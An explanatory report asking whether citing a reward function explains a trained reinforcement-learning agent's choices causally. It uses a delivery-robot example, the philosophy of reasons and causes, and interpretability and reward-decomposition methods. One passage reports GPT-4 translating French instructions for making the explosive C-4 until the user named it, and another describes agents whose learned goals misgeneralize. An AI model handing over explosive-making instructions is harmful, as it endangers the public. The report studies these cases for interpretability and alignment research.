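# Do Reward-Function Explanations Give the Causes of a Trained Agent's Behaviour, or Only Rationalize It?

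## What a reward-function explanation says about a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, a reward function scores what happens, and a training procedure changes the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers have trained robots and Go-playing programs this way, and AI companies use the same methods to finish training language models. People naturally cite the reward function when asked why an agent did something, for example, by saying that it went left because it weights safety above speed. A reward-function explanation is an account of this kind, which explains a choice by how much the agent supposedly cares about particular outcomes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the reward an agent is seeking among the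 standard things one can cite to explain its action.

### A delivery robot

A robot that carries parcels along office corridors gets an observation from its camera and other sensors at every step. It then takes an action, such as driving at full speed, slowing to walking pace, turning or stopping. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introduction to reinforcement learning distinguishes the observation from the state, which is a complete description of the world at that moment. A person behind a closed door is part of the state but not of the observation. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. In most current work the policy is a neural network, which is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights.

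The robot's engineers write this reward function:

reward = 10 × (parcel delivered) − 50 × (collision) − 0.1 × (energy used)

"Parcel delivered" and "collision" equal 1 on a step where the event happens and 0 on every other step. The numbers 10, 50 and 0.1 are the reward weights, which the engineers chose by hand. They are different from the network weights, which may number in the millions and which nobody chose.

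An agent is trained to maximize its return, the total reward over time. Most methods discount the return, so a reward counts for less the later it comes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. A reward of 1 is worth 0.99^15, or 0.86, if it arrives after 15 steps, and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

We can use those figures to work through one choice, such as how fast the robot should approach a doorway from which people sometimes step out. At full speed it will deliver the parcel in 15 steps, with a 2 percent chance of bumping into someone. At walking pace it will take 17 steps and hit nobody. A bump does not stop the delivery, and the trip uses one point's worth of energy at either speed.

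| | Delivery | Collision | Energy | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 8.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 6.6 |
| Walking pace | 8.4 | 0 | −1.0 | 7.4 |

The last column shows what a value function estimates, which is the total future reward to expect from a state, or from taking a given action in that state. Slowing down is the better choice by 0.8. If the engineers had set the collision weight at 5 instead of 50, full speed would score 7.5 and be the better choice. The arithmetic therefore gives some support to the explanation "it slowed because it weights collisions heavily", and an agent that calculated this table before acting would slow down because of the weight of 50. Whether a trained robot does this depends on what it learned in training.

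### How reward changes the network

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes two ways of getting a policy without first learning a model of the environment. Value-based methods learn to estimate the numbers in the last column and derive the action from those estimates. Policy-optimization methods, which include policy-gradient training, train a network that represents the policy directly. According to OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, the key idea of policy-gradient training is to raise the probability of actions that lead to higher return and lower the probability of the others.

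The robot's training works roughly as follows. The network starts with arbitrary weights. Given the view of the doorway, it outputs a probability for each action, say 50 percent for full speed and 50 percent for walking pace. The training program draws an action at random according to these probabilities, the robot carries it out, and this repeats until the run ends. For each step, the program then adds up the discounted reward from that step onward, called the return. It also works out which way to nudge each weight to make the action taken slightly more probable given that observation. It moves the weights that way, further if the return was large, or the opposite way if the return was negative, and then starts another run.

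Murphy writes the simplest version, an algorithm by the name of REINFORCE, as

θ ← θ + η · Σₖ γᵏ⁻¹ · Gₖ · ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ)

θ stands for the network weights, η for a small step size and γ for the discount factor. Gₖ is the return from step k onward, and the last factor is the direction of weight change that makes action aₖ more probable in state sₖ. Reward enters only through Gₖ, which scales the update and determines its sign.

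Engineers usually subtract a baseline from the return, commonly an estimate of the state's value, so that the push depends on whether a run went better or worse than expected. At the doorway, a network that chooses evenly between slowing and speeding has an expected return of 7.0. A run at walking pace scores 7.4 and makes slowing a little more likely. In 49 out of 50 full-speed runs nobody steps out, the run scores 7.6, and training makes speeding more likely. The fiftieth ends in a bump and a score of −42.4, which pushes the weights hard the other way. Over many full-speed runs the push on speeding averages −0.4 per run, so the network learns to slow down. With a collision weight of 5, the average push would have favoured speeding.

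The number 50 therefore influenced the trained network, through a long series of updates that ends when training does. The engineers then load the finished network into the robot. In OpenAI's implementation, one line of code runs a saved policy, taking an observation and returning an action. The reward function is not an input, so the engineers could delete it and the robot would drive exactly as before.

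Many training set-ups pair the policy, called the actor, with a critic, a network that estimates value and supplies the baseline. Murphy notes that engineers often build the two as a single network with separate outputs. Such a network can estimate value while it picks an action, but the action may not depend on that estimate.

The field's usual language blurs all this. OpenAI notes that people often use "policy" and "agent" interchangeably, as in "The policy is trying to maximize reward." Murphy's book gives two accounts of where reward comes from. In its opening diagram, the agent computes its own rewards by comparing its situation with an internal goal, while in the standard mathematical set-up the environment sends them. Neither account fits the delivery robot on its rounds, because nothing computes a reward any more. Murphy also cites the 2004 "reward hypothesis" that everything we mean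 by goals and purposes "can be well thought of as" the maximization of cumulative reward. That wording leaves open whether the agent itself does the maximizing or we only describe it that way.

### Where the reward in the explanation comes from

Someone who explains the robot by its reward weights may have taken them from the training code, citing 50 because the engineers wrote 50. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method based on this practice, called reward decomposition, in which the designer splits the reward into a sum of meaningful terms before learning starts, so that people can later inspect a choice as a trade-off between them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) applied the method to agents that learn a value for every action and take the action with the highest value. It displayed each action's value as a row of "reward bars",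 one for each type of reward. In a strategy game, the types might be damage to the enemy and damage to one's own side. The doorway table above shows the same information in numbers.

A reward function can also be inferred from behaviour. A building manager who has never seen the training code could collect the robot's logs and look for the reward weights under which its driving makes most sense. This is inverse reinforcement learning, and economists have long done much the same with people. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and report what they believe to be the largest published application. A team used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters, which captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Route recommendations based on it were 16 to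 24 percent better. Both traditions assume that the people or agents under study are maximizing some expected reward, and in both, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. At the doorway, for example, every collision weight above 10 favours slowing down if the other numbers stay the same.

The two sources may disagree. The manager's logs might fit a collision weight of 200 even though the engineers set it to 50, perhaps because the robot also slows down near doors that nobody uses. Yet the engineer and the manager would both say that the robot slowed "because it weights collisions heavily". The engineer is describing how the robot was trained and the manager is describing a pattern in its driving, and neither has looked at the network.

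### Looking inside the network

Every number in the network can be inspected, but it is hard to know what the numbers do. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Interpretability is the research field that tries to find out what models learn, and a few of its tools come up repeatedly below.

Activations are the values that a network's internal units take while it processes an input. They change with the camera input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed after training.

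A probe is a small separate model, often linear, that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the distance to the nearest person, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it ("Decodability is not causality", Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

In ablation, researchers set a group of activations to zero, or to their average, and check whether the behaviour changes. Zhang and colleagues count this among the methods that test for causes, but say it takes a lot of computation because each part of the network requires a separate run.

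Activation editing changes a network's activations without erasing them. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, covers two common forms. In activation patching, researchers take activations from a run on one input and insert them at the same place in the network during a run on another. In activation steering, they shift the activations along a chosen direction. With patching, for instance, researchers could copy activations from a moment when somebody was stepping out of the doorway, insert them into a run down an empty corridor, and see whether the robot slows down.

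These surveys deal mostly with language models, but the operations also work on a robot's network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises treating any description of a component's role as a hypothesis until someone has validated it, whichever tool suggested it.

### A state at work, or a pattern

The explanation "It slowed because it weights collisions heavily" may refer to an internal state of the robot that represents how bad collisions are and that caused it to slow at the doorway. Or it may only describe a pattern in the robot's driving that something else produces. In that case the explanation is a rationalization, an account that makes the choice look sensible without citing its cause.

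A network could avoid collisions without estimating the risk of hitting somebody. Suppose people in the training building only ever stepped out of doorways. A network that slows whenever a door frame fills part of the image would then avoid the same collisions and collect the same reward as one that estimates the risk. Training would not favour either network, and their logs from that building would look alike.

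It is harder to say when an agent has a goal represented inside it. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) say that a policy plans towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, an agent that has separate learned models for predicting what will happen and for predicting reward, and that compares possible sequences of actions by their predicted reward. The delivery robot's single network has no part designated for either prediction. Ngo and colleagues think such a network could still come to represent outcomes and plans implicitly in its weights and activations, and they call the extent to which existing networks do so an important open question.

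The difference shows in a new setting, such as an open warehouse floor where people cross from any side and there are no door frames. If a representation of collision risk governs the robot's speed, and still picks out people there, the robot should slow for them. If door frames govern its speed, it will drive at people at full speed. Something close to this happened in a toy environment that Ngo and colleagues describe, where agents were rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key per box. During training there were more boxes than keys. When the experimenters reversed the proportion, the agents still collected keys competently, even though most of the keys had no box to open. Anyone who had explained the earlier key-collecting by the value of open boxes would have predicted wrongly.

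Economists also infer preferences to make this sort of prediction. Rawat and Rust use the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so past data provide almost no evidence of what a lower tax would do. The economists who studied it estimated what car buyers want and computed their choices under tax rates that Denmark had never tried. This method works only if the inferred preferences still govern choices after the tax changes. The building manager who wants to send the robot to the warehouse is making the same assumption about the robot, and can't check it with the logs from the office corridors.

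## What it takes for a reason to be a cause

Philosophers have long asked the building manager's question about people. If Gilbert kneels because he has decided to propose to Gertrude, did the decision cause him to kneel? Candlish and Damnjanovic (2013) use this example in *Reasons, actions, and the will* and report that in the early 1960s many philosophers would have said no, because they thought reasons could not be causes. The philosopher Donald Davidson overturned that consensus in his 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". The arguments on both sides help show what someone must establish before citing a reward function as the cause of a choice.

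### Having a reason and acting for it

Davidson held that giving someone's reason for an action means naming two attitudes, a desire or value and a belief that the action will serve it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. These attitudes make the visit look sensible from Larry's point of view. Davidson called every explanation of this kind a rationalization and meant no criticism by it, whereas this report has so far used the word for explanations that leave out the cause.

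Suppose Larry also wants a cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. He now has two reasons to go, and either would make the visit sensible, but we can stipulate that he goes for the haircut. Davidson's argument starts from cases like this:

1. A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, and still not perform it for that reason.
2. An explanation by reasons must therefore do more than show that the action was sensible given what the person wanted and believed. It must also justify the word "because".
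3. Causation would justify it. The wish for a haircut got Larry out of the house and the wish for a soda did not.
4. Nobody has a better account of the difference, so we should accept that the reasons which explain actions also cause them.

Queloz (2018) points out in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism* that the last step makes this argument an inference to the best explanation. This leaves opponents with the challenge of finding something other than causation that separates a reason Larry merely has from the reason he acts on.

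The delivery robot at the doorway is in a similar position to Larry. Slowing scores higher under the reward function, and the robot slows. Both would also be true if its network slowed whenever it detected a door frame. Calculating the reward and watching the robot therefore show that the reason and the action agree, but not that the reason produced the action.

### The logical-connection argument

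Davidson's opponents, mostly influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein, thought that explaining an action by reasons serves a different purpose from explaining it by causes. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises an arm to signal a turn. When we learn that the driver was signalling, we understand what the movement was, and Melden thought no report of an earlier event could give us that understanding. In *Intention*, first published in 1957, Anscombe (2025) observed that people can often tell without observation what made them jump, and that causes of this kind are hard to distinguish from reasons. She wanted to identify a special sense of the question "Why?" that asks for a reason for acting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she did not clearly hold all the views that Davidson attacked.

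Melden relied mainly on the logical-connection argument. David Hume had taught that a cause and its effect are separate things, so we must be able to identify the cause without mentioning the effect. We can describe a spark without mentioning the explosion that follows. An intention to signal seems different, because raising an arm counts as intentionally signalling only if the driver meant to signal. Melden argued that the intention and the action are connected by meaning, and so cannot be connected as cause and effect.

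Davidson replied that this confuses events with our descriptions of them. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, yet the sun and the burnt skin are separate things. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by definition, but the event it refers to still caused the fire. *The Logical Connection Argument*, a thesis by Cam (1978), likewise traces the argument to Hume's demand for distinct existences, from which Melden and others drew a demand about how we describe causes and effects.

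Most philosophers found the reply convincing, though it only removes an objection. An explanation that describes a cause in terms of its effect can still be causal, but we need grounds for thinking that the cause exists. With sunburn, we have plenty of independent evidence of the sun.

### A reward read off the behaviour it explains

Suppose a manager fits a reward function to a robot's logs and gets a collision weight of 200. Asked why the robot slowed at a certain door on Tuesday, the manager answers that it weights collisions at 200. But the evidence for that weight is that the robot slows at doors, including on Tuesday. So far, the answer means only that the robot drives as something with that weight would drive.

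Davidson discussed the comparable case of saying that a sugar cube dissolved because it was soluble. This explains only a little, because solubility is by definition a tendency to dissolve in water. A crystal structure that experiments had linked to dissolving would explain much more. He denied that desires are as uninformative as solubility, since a desire also shows itself in feelings and other actions.

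The manager therefore needs evidence that the collision weight is a cause, and it has to come from somewhere other than the logs used to infer the weight. Fitting the weight to January's logs and predicting February's would remove the obvious circularity. However, if the building and the doors are the same in February, a door-frame rule will predict just as well, as will other reward functions that fit the January logs equally. Better evidence would come from testing in a place without door frames, or from the network's activations. The manager's weight might describe a real internal state, just as "sunburn" refers to a real sun, but the logs alone can't show that.

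### Answers that do without causes

Some philosophers still think Davidson's challenge has a non-causal answer, and Kietzmann (2022) sets out two in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*. According to Anscombe, people know what they are doing and why without observing themselves, and on this view the reason they act on is the one that is part of that knowledge. Self-deception is a problem for this view, as in Kietzmann's example of Adrian, who gives money to a friend in difficulty and sincerely thinks he is doing it to help, when his real motive is to appear generous. Georg Henrik von Wright's answer works better for such cases. He thought the real reason is the one that makes best sense of the action given the agent's situation, character and history, with the agent's own word normally carrying great weight.

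D'Oro, in *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*, applies a similar method to Maria, who cycles to work. Cycling would both help the environment and help her lose weight. If she belongs to the Green party, always recycles and switches off every appliance at night, the environment is the more plausible reason. If that leaves us unsure, we can ask whether she would still cycle if she were naturally thin. D'Oro admits that the method will sometimes end in a tie. The causalist in the dialogue replies that there is a fact about why Maria cycles even when nobody can discover it, and that D'Oro's method treats her like a character in a novel. D'Oro answers that bringing in causes to break the tie changes the subject, like settling a tennis set with a game of football.

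Another complaint is that causalism is no practical help. Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, argues that calling reasons causes does nothing to explain how we work out which reasons someone acted on. D'Oro's anti-causalist doubts that we would see a person's reasons even if we opened their skull.

This has much less force for a neural network, because researchers can open it, change one part and run it again. Non-causal methods also have less evidence to draw on. A delivery robot has no self-knowledge to consult and no history beyond its logs. A language model can give an account of its reasons, but people make up such accounts while believing them, and a model's may be no more reliable.

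Queloz proposes a reconciliation. He agrees with the Wittgensteinians that reasons are not causes, because a reason is the content of an attitude (what somebody believes or wants). But an explanation can be causal without naming the event that was the cause. We can explain a crash by saying that the driver was drunk, even if we don't know what set it off. Similarly, when a blow causes a fragile glass to break, the fragility explains why the blow had that effect. Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, likewise separates the claim that explanations by reasons are causal from the claim that reasons are mental states that cause actions, and argues only against the second.

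If Queloz is right, "it slowed because it weights collisions heavily" requires some feature of the network that explains why the sight of a doorway led to slowing, and "weights collisions heavily" has to be a fair description of that feature. The network doesn't need a part with the number 50 in it, but a door-frame detector would not be enough, because "weights collisions heavily" does not fairly describe one.

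### The climber's grip

Even when a reason causes behaviour, it may do so in the wrong way. In Davidson's best-known example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening the grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves the climber that the climber's hands shake and the rope slips. The want and belief would make letting go sensible, and they caused it, but the climber did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. Davidson concluded that reasons must cause an action "in the right way", but despaired of spelling out what that way is.

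The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempted repairs. One requires the action to be sensitive to circumstances. Someone who lets go on purpose will pull harder if the rope is sticky and will deal with any safety latch, whereas shaking hands do neither. Harry Frankfurt proposed that the want must keep guiding the movement while it happens. Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, doubts that we can find the right way for a reason to cause an action by examining one belief and one desire, since they count as reasons only through their connections with the rest of a person's mind. None of this has settled the philosophical problem, but an experimenter can look for sensitivity and guidance.

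Suppose researchers find a group of activations in the delivery robot that seems to encode its destination, room 7. When they set these activations to zero, the robot spins on the spot. The activations clearly matter to the driving, but so does the camera, and covering the lens might also make the robot spin. The robot has lost control of its movement, much as the climber lost control of his grip.

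A more telling experiment would change the activations to the values that seem to stand for room 12. If the activations encode a goal that guides the robot, it should now act to reach room 12, steering around a cart left in its way and stopping at the right door. Random edits of the same size should not have this effect. If the robot finds room 12 from some corridors and gets lost in others, the activations have some influence on where it goes, but calling them its goal overstates their role.

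### Is a good pattern enough?

Daniel Dennett would have questioned the need to find anything like a destination inside the robot. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he argued that a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. In one of his examples, the designer of a rival program said that a chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program, although nothing in its code amounted to a rule about moving the queen early. The habit emerged from everything else the program did. In "Real Patterns" (1991) Dennett added that such a pattern is real, not just a convenient fiction, if it lets us predict what happens from much less information than a complete description would require.

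Even on Dennett's view, a reward function can fit a log of the robot's behaviour and still be false, because a pattern of avoiding collisions includes what the robot would do where nobody has watched it. If it drives at people in the warehouse, Dennett can say that it never had the goal of avoiding them, or that it had some cruder goal.

Jerry Fodor and other representationalists set a stricter condition. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor held that a goal can cause behaviour only if something in the system represents it and the system's processes operate on that representation. Ned Block had shown in 1981 why behaviour might not be enough. He imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. We can imagine a similar robot that stores a speed for every possible camera image, copied from a robot that calculates collision risk. The two would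 drive identically everywhere, but nobody could make the table robot more careful by changing the weight it gives to collision risk, because it has only individual table entries to change.

Dennett's standard seems enough for someone who only wants to predict how the robot will drive, provided the predictions have passed tests in the relevant conditions. Someone who wants to change the robot's goal, or to say which mechanism made it slow down, needs the representationalist's standard.

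### Triggers, wiring and interventions

The engineers' explanation, which cites the 50 in the training code, gives what Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) calls a structuring cause, as distinct from a triggering cause. When a room cools and a thermostat switches on the furnace, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the furnace came on just then. The structuring cause is the electrician's work, which explains why a drop in temperature turns on the furnace at all. For the robot, the view of a doorway triggers the slowing, and training with a collision weight of 50 is the structuring cause that connected such views with low speeds.

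So the engineers may be citing a genuine cause. But the 50 would be a structuring cause of the slowing whether the network estimates risk or detects door frames. Dretske thought that learning can give an internal state its meaning by putting it in control of behaviour because of what it indicates. In the training building, however, a door frame was also a sign that somebody might step out, so his account does not easily decide whether the state represents door frames or people.

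James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a test for causal claims. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention has to change X without affecting Y by any other route. A falling barometer precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring on a storm, so the reading is not a cause of the storm.

Four interventions on the robot would give different results:

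- The engineers change the collision weight from 50 to 5 and train a new network. Training now favours full speed at the doorway, so the weight was a cause of the slowing. Changing it from 50 to 20 would have made no difference there, since 20 still favours slowing.
- They change the weight in the code after training has ended. The robot drives as before.
- The manager changes the 200 in the fitted model. Again the robot drives as before, and the number is like the barometer's needle.
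- Researchers change the activations that seem to encode collision risk. The result depends on what the network learned, and nobody can work it out from the reward function.

Woodward's account also narrows the gap between Davidson and his critics. D'Oro presents the question of whether Maria would still cycle if she were thin as a way to avoid appealing to causes. For Woodward, it is a question about causes, as long as we imagine changing her weight and nothing else that bears on her cycling.

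### Four claims in one sentence

"It slowed because it weights collisions heavily" can therefore express four different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | The reward function predicts the agent's choices | It forecasts choices in new conditions better than simpler rules do | The agent's choices go against it in conditions it should cover |
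| Training | This reward function, applied in training, shaped the policy | Training records show its use, and retraining with other weights changes the behaviour | The records show a different reward, or retraining with other weights makes no difference |
| Representation | The trained network has an internal state that encodes the objective | A probe can read the objective from the activations, even where the objective and its usual signs come apart | The state follows only a usual sign, such as door frames, or thorough searches find nothing |
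| Operative | That internal state guides the choices in the way the objective would make sensible | Editing the state produces behaviour suited to the new objective | Editing it leaves the choices alone or merely disrupts them |

The operative claim implies the representation claim, but otherwise any of them can be true without the others. The predictive claim is true of the table robot, which has no representation of collision risk. The training claim is true of a door-frame network trained with a weight of 50. A network may encode risk to estimate value but not use the estimate to choose its speed, which makes the representation claim true and the operative claim false. A robot with worn brakes may hit people, contrary to prediction, even though the goal of avoiding them guides its behaviour.

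A failed search for a representation is weaker evidence than a failed prediction, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong place or used too simple a probe.

An explanation is accurate if it matches the behaviour, whatever the reason for the match. It is faithful if it cites what produces the behaviour and correctly describes how. People who say that a robot cares about collisions usually mean what they would mean about a person, which requires the operative claim to be true. Engineers who mean only that they penalized collisions in training are making the training claim, which their records may be enough to support.

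### A formal test of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, try to define mathematically what it is to act for the sake of an outcome. In the simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were sure to burn anyway.

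The full definition uses a causal model with variables for the agent's decision, for chance events and for utility, which is how good the result is for the agent. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes a set of outcomes Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

E is the expected value. The definition fixes Y only in certain settings, which are particular ways the chance events could turn out. To exclude side effects, it also requires that no smaller set of outcomes or settings satisfy the inequality.

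At the doorway, π is walking pace, with an expected return of 7.4, and π′ is full speed, with 6.6. The chance event, somebody stepping out, has a probability of 2 percent. If we fix the outcome "no collision" for the runs in which somebody does, full speed no longer loses the 1.0 for collisions, and its expected return rises to 7.6. Since 7.4 ≤ 7.6, the robot intends to avoid the collision. With nothing fixed, the inequality would be 7.4 ≤ 6.6, which is false, so the condition about smaller sets also holds. In runs where nobody steps out, the robot would have hit nobody at either speed, and the definition does not count its safe passage as intentional.

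Slowing down also makes the parcel late. If we guarantee that the parcel takes 17 steps even at full speed, the value of full speed falls to 6.4. Since 7.4 ≤ 6.4 is false, the late delivery is a side effect.

These figures all come from the engineers' reward function, but the definition requires the agent's own model of the world and its own utility. Using the engineers' figures assumes that the robot has something equivalent inside it and chooses accordingly, which is the claim in question. The definition makes that claim more precise but provides no evidence for it.

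Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural definition of intention for agents whose beliefs nobody can examine. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make it change its policy. The manager could test the robot by putting a glass barrier across the doorway. A robot that slows to avoid people, and can tell that the barrier will stop them, should now pass at full speed, while a network that responds to door frames will still slow down. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the agent maximizes expected utility under every possible intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. They acknowledge that it is unclear how far agents such as language models meet these conditions.

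One of Ward and colleagues' trials with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, shows how the behavioural test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that the name may have led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, so it was not a clean intervention in Woodward's sense. The behavioural definition thus captures a demanding form of the predictive claim, one that covers situations an experimenter has deliberately changed. It supports the operative claim only for an agent that comes close to the ideal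 maximizer in the proof.

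## Checking whether the agent consults reward terms when it chooses

Engineers can check part of the operative claim without watching the robot drive, by reading its program to see which quantities go into each choice. If the program never looks up a number for collisions, the robot can't be using the reward function's weight of 50 when it chooses what to do at the doorway.

### Changing the reward after training

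Suppose the engineers build three different versions of the delivery robot and train each with the same reward function. They then change the collision weight from 50 to 5 without retraining any of them.

One version is a planner. It predicts what will follow from each possible action, scores the predicted futures and takes the action with the best score. If it scores them with the engineers' own formula, the robot speeds up at the next doorway, because under the new weight full speed scores 7.5 and walking pace 7.4. If it uses a learned reward model, as PlaNet does, the engineers have to retrain or replace that model before the new weight has any effect.

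Another version uses Q-learning. It has no model of the future, only a stored estimate Q of the value of each action in each state, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. During training, each step adjusts an estimate as follows:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions available there. The collision weight enters through r and is combined with everything else into a single number. After the engineers' change the robot still slows down, because it chooses by comparing its stored values, which are still 7.4 for walking pace and 6.6 for full speed, and does not consult the weight. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, call such estimates cached. They are quick to look up, but a change in reward makes many of them out of date at once, and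 the agent needs extensive new learning to correct them.

The remaining version is an actor-critic robot, which consults neither the reward function nor the critic when it chooses. The engineers can delete both once training ends, so the new weight has no effect on the frozen actor. The original weight of 50 is at most a historical cause of the slowing, what Dretske calls a structuring cause. This is one reason some researchers deny that trained agents optimize reward.

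A list of an agent's parts is not enough to tell these designs apart. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained DreamerV3 to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. DreamerV3 has a model of its world, a learned reward predictor and a critic, as a planner might, but it acts by sampling from its actor "without lookahead planning" and uses imagined futures only in training. Murphy notes that Dreamer grew out of PlaNet, which does plan when it acts.

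Engineers can also use a critic after training. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) keeps the value model from language models trained with PPO, a common actor-critic method, and uses it to guide a search through possible continuations of a text. The same training run can thus yield one system that uses value estimates when it chooses and another that doesn't, so an explanation has to be about the deployed system.

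Some critics use information that the actor never receives. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, show mathematically, for a simple class of critics, why this can help when different situations look alike to the agent. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026), the critic received the true fault state of a craft's thrusters but the actor did not. A simple memoryless actor then reached 66.4 percent on one fault test, against 4.8 percent for the same design trained with an ordinary critic. So the critic's estimates can strongly influence what a policy learns, even though the policy doesn't use them when it runs.

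An actor could still have learned its own estimate of collision risk. Dreamer's actor even takes as input the same internal state that the reward predictor uses. Reading the code shows only that the actor does not get its choices from the reward function or the critic.

Psychologists run a similar test on animals, called devaluation. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a nutritional drink. Before one test the mice were given that flavour to drink for 45 minutes, and before another test a different flavour. The lever delivered nothing during either test, so the mice could not learn the drink's new value by pressing. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, which is evidence that the drink's current value affected their choice, since a habit would persist whatever the drink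 was worth.

The frozen actor's behaviour looks like a habit by this standard, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the mice could feel that they had drunk enough, while the robot cannot detect an edit to a file it never reads.

### One value for each reward term

Engineers can also build a Q-learning agent that keeps the reward terms separate until it chooses an action. It learns a value estimate for each reward term, adds up the estimates for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues proposed this design in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019) as a way to explain decisions. In their opening example, a racing car swerves, and a single value does not show whether it did so to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle.

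Suppose the delivery robot works this way and comes to a fork in the corridor:

| | Delivery | Collision | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| Right | 5.0 | −0.2 | −2.5 | 2.3 |
| Left minus right | +1.0 | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

The robot goes left. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. They also define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, because some agents have ten or more reward terms. To find it, we add up the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 0.8 for collisions. We then add its advantages, starting with the largest, until they outweigh that sum. Delivery, at 1.0, is enough by itself, so energy is left out. A matching rule picks the fewest disadvantages that show why all the listed advantages were needed, which here means collisions. The resulting explanation is that the robot went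 left because the gain in delivery outweighed the greater risk of a collision.

If the engineers double the collision weight, the collision terms become −2.0 and −0.4. Left now totals 2.0 and right 2.1, so the robot turns right. The choice switches when the weight passes 93.75, which is 1.875 times its original value of 50. The engineers can make this change in a finished robot by multiplying the collision estimate before the program adds it to the others. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense, and it shows that the collision estimate is a cause of the choice.

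The method can also correct an explanation that seems obvious. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft. The agents received rewards for landing safely, penalties for crashing, and "shaping" rewards, which designers add to guide learning, for things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. The shaping terms settled almost every decision and the crash term hardly mattered, even though most people would explain a burst of the main engine near the ground by the danger of crashing.

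### Are the terms faithful by construction?

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that, with this method, looking at the type of reward an agent seeks to maximize is "sufficient" for understanding its choice. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that the separate values reflect the agent's true policy because the agent learns them in training, whereas many other explanations come from analysing an agent after training. They are right about the last step of the calculation, where the program adds these values and compares the totals, but there are problems with how the values arise and what people infer from them.

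The terms are learned predictions, and they can be badly wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an earlier training method called HRA in a small grid world with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. In the cell directly below the treasure, the agent walked into a wall again and again until the episode ended. Its separate values revealed why. HRA trains each term as if the agent will act for that term alone from then on, by moving the estimate towards

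r_c + γ · max Q_c(s′, a′)

where c is the term in question. The treasure estimate assumed that the agent would soon step up and take the treasure, and the gold estimate assumed that it would go and fetch the gold. Walking into the wall seemed to keep both prospects open, while taking the treasure would end the episode. "It went right because it expected gold as well" is therefore a correct report of the calculation, but anyone who took it as a forecast of what the agent would go on to do would be wrong.

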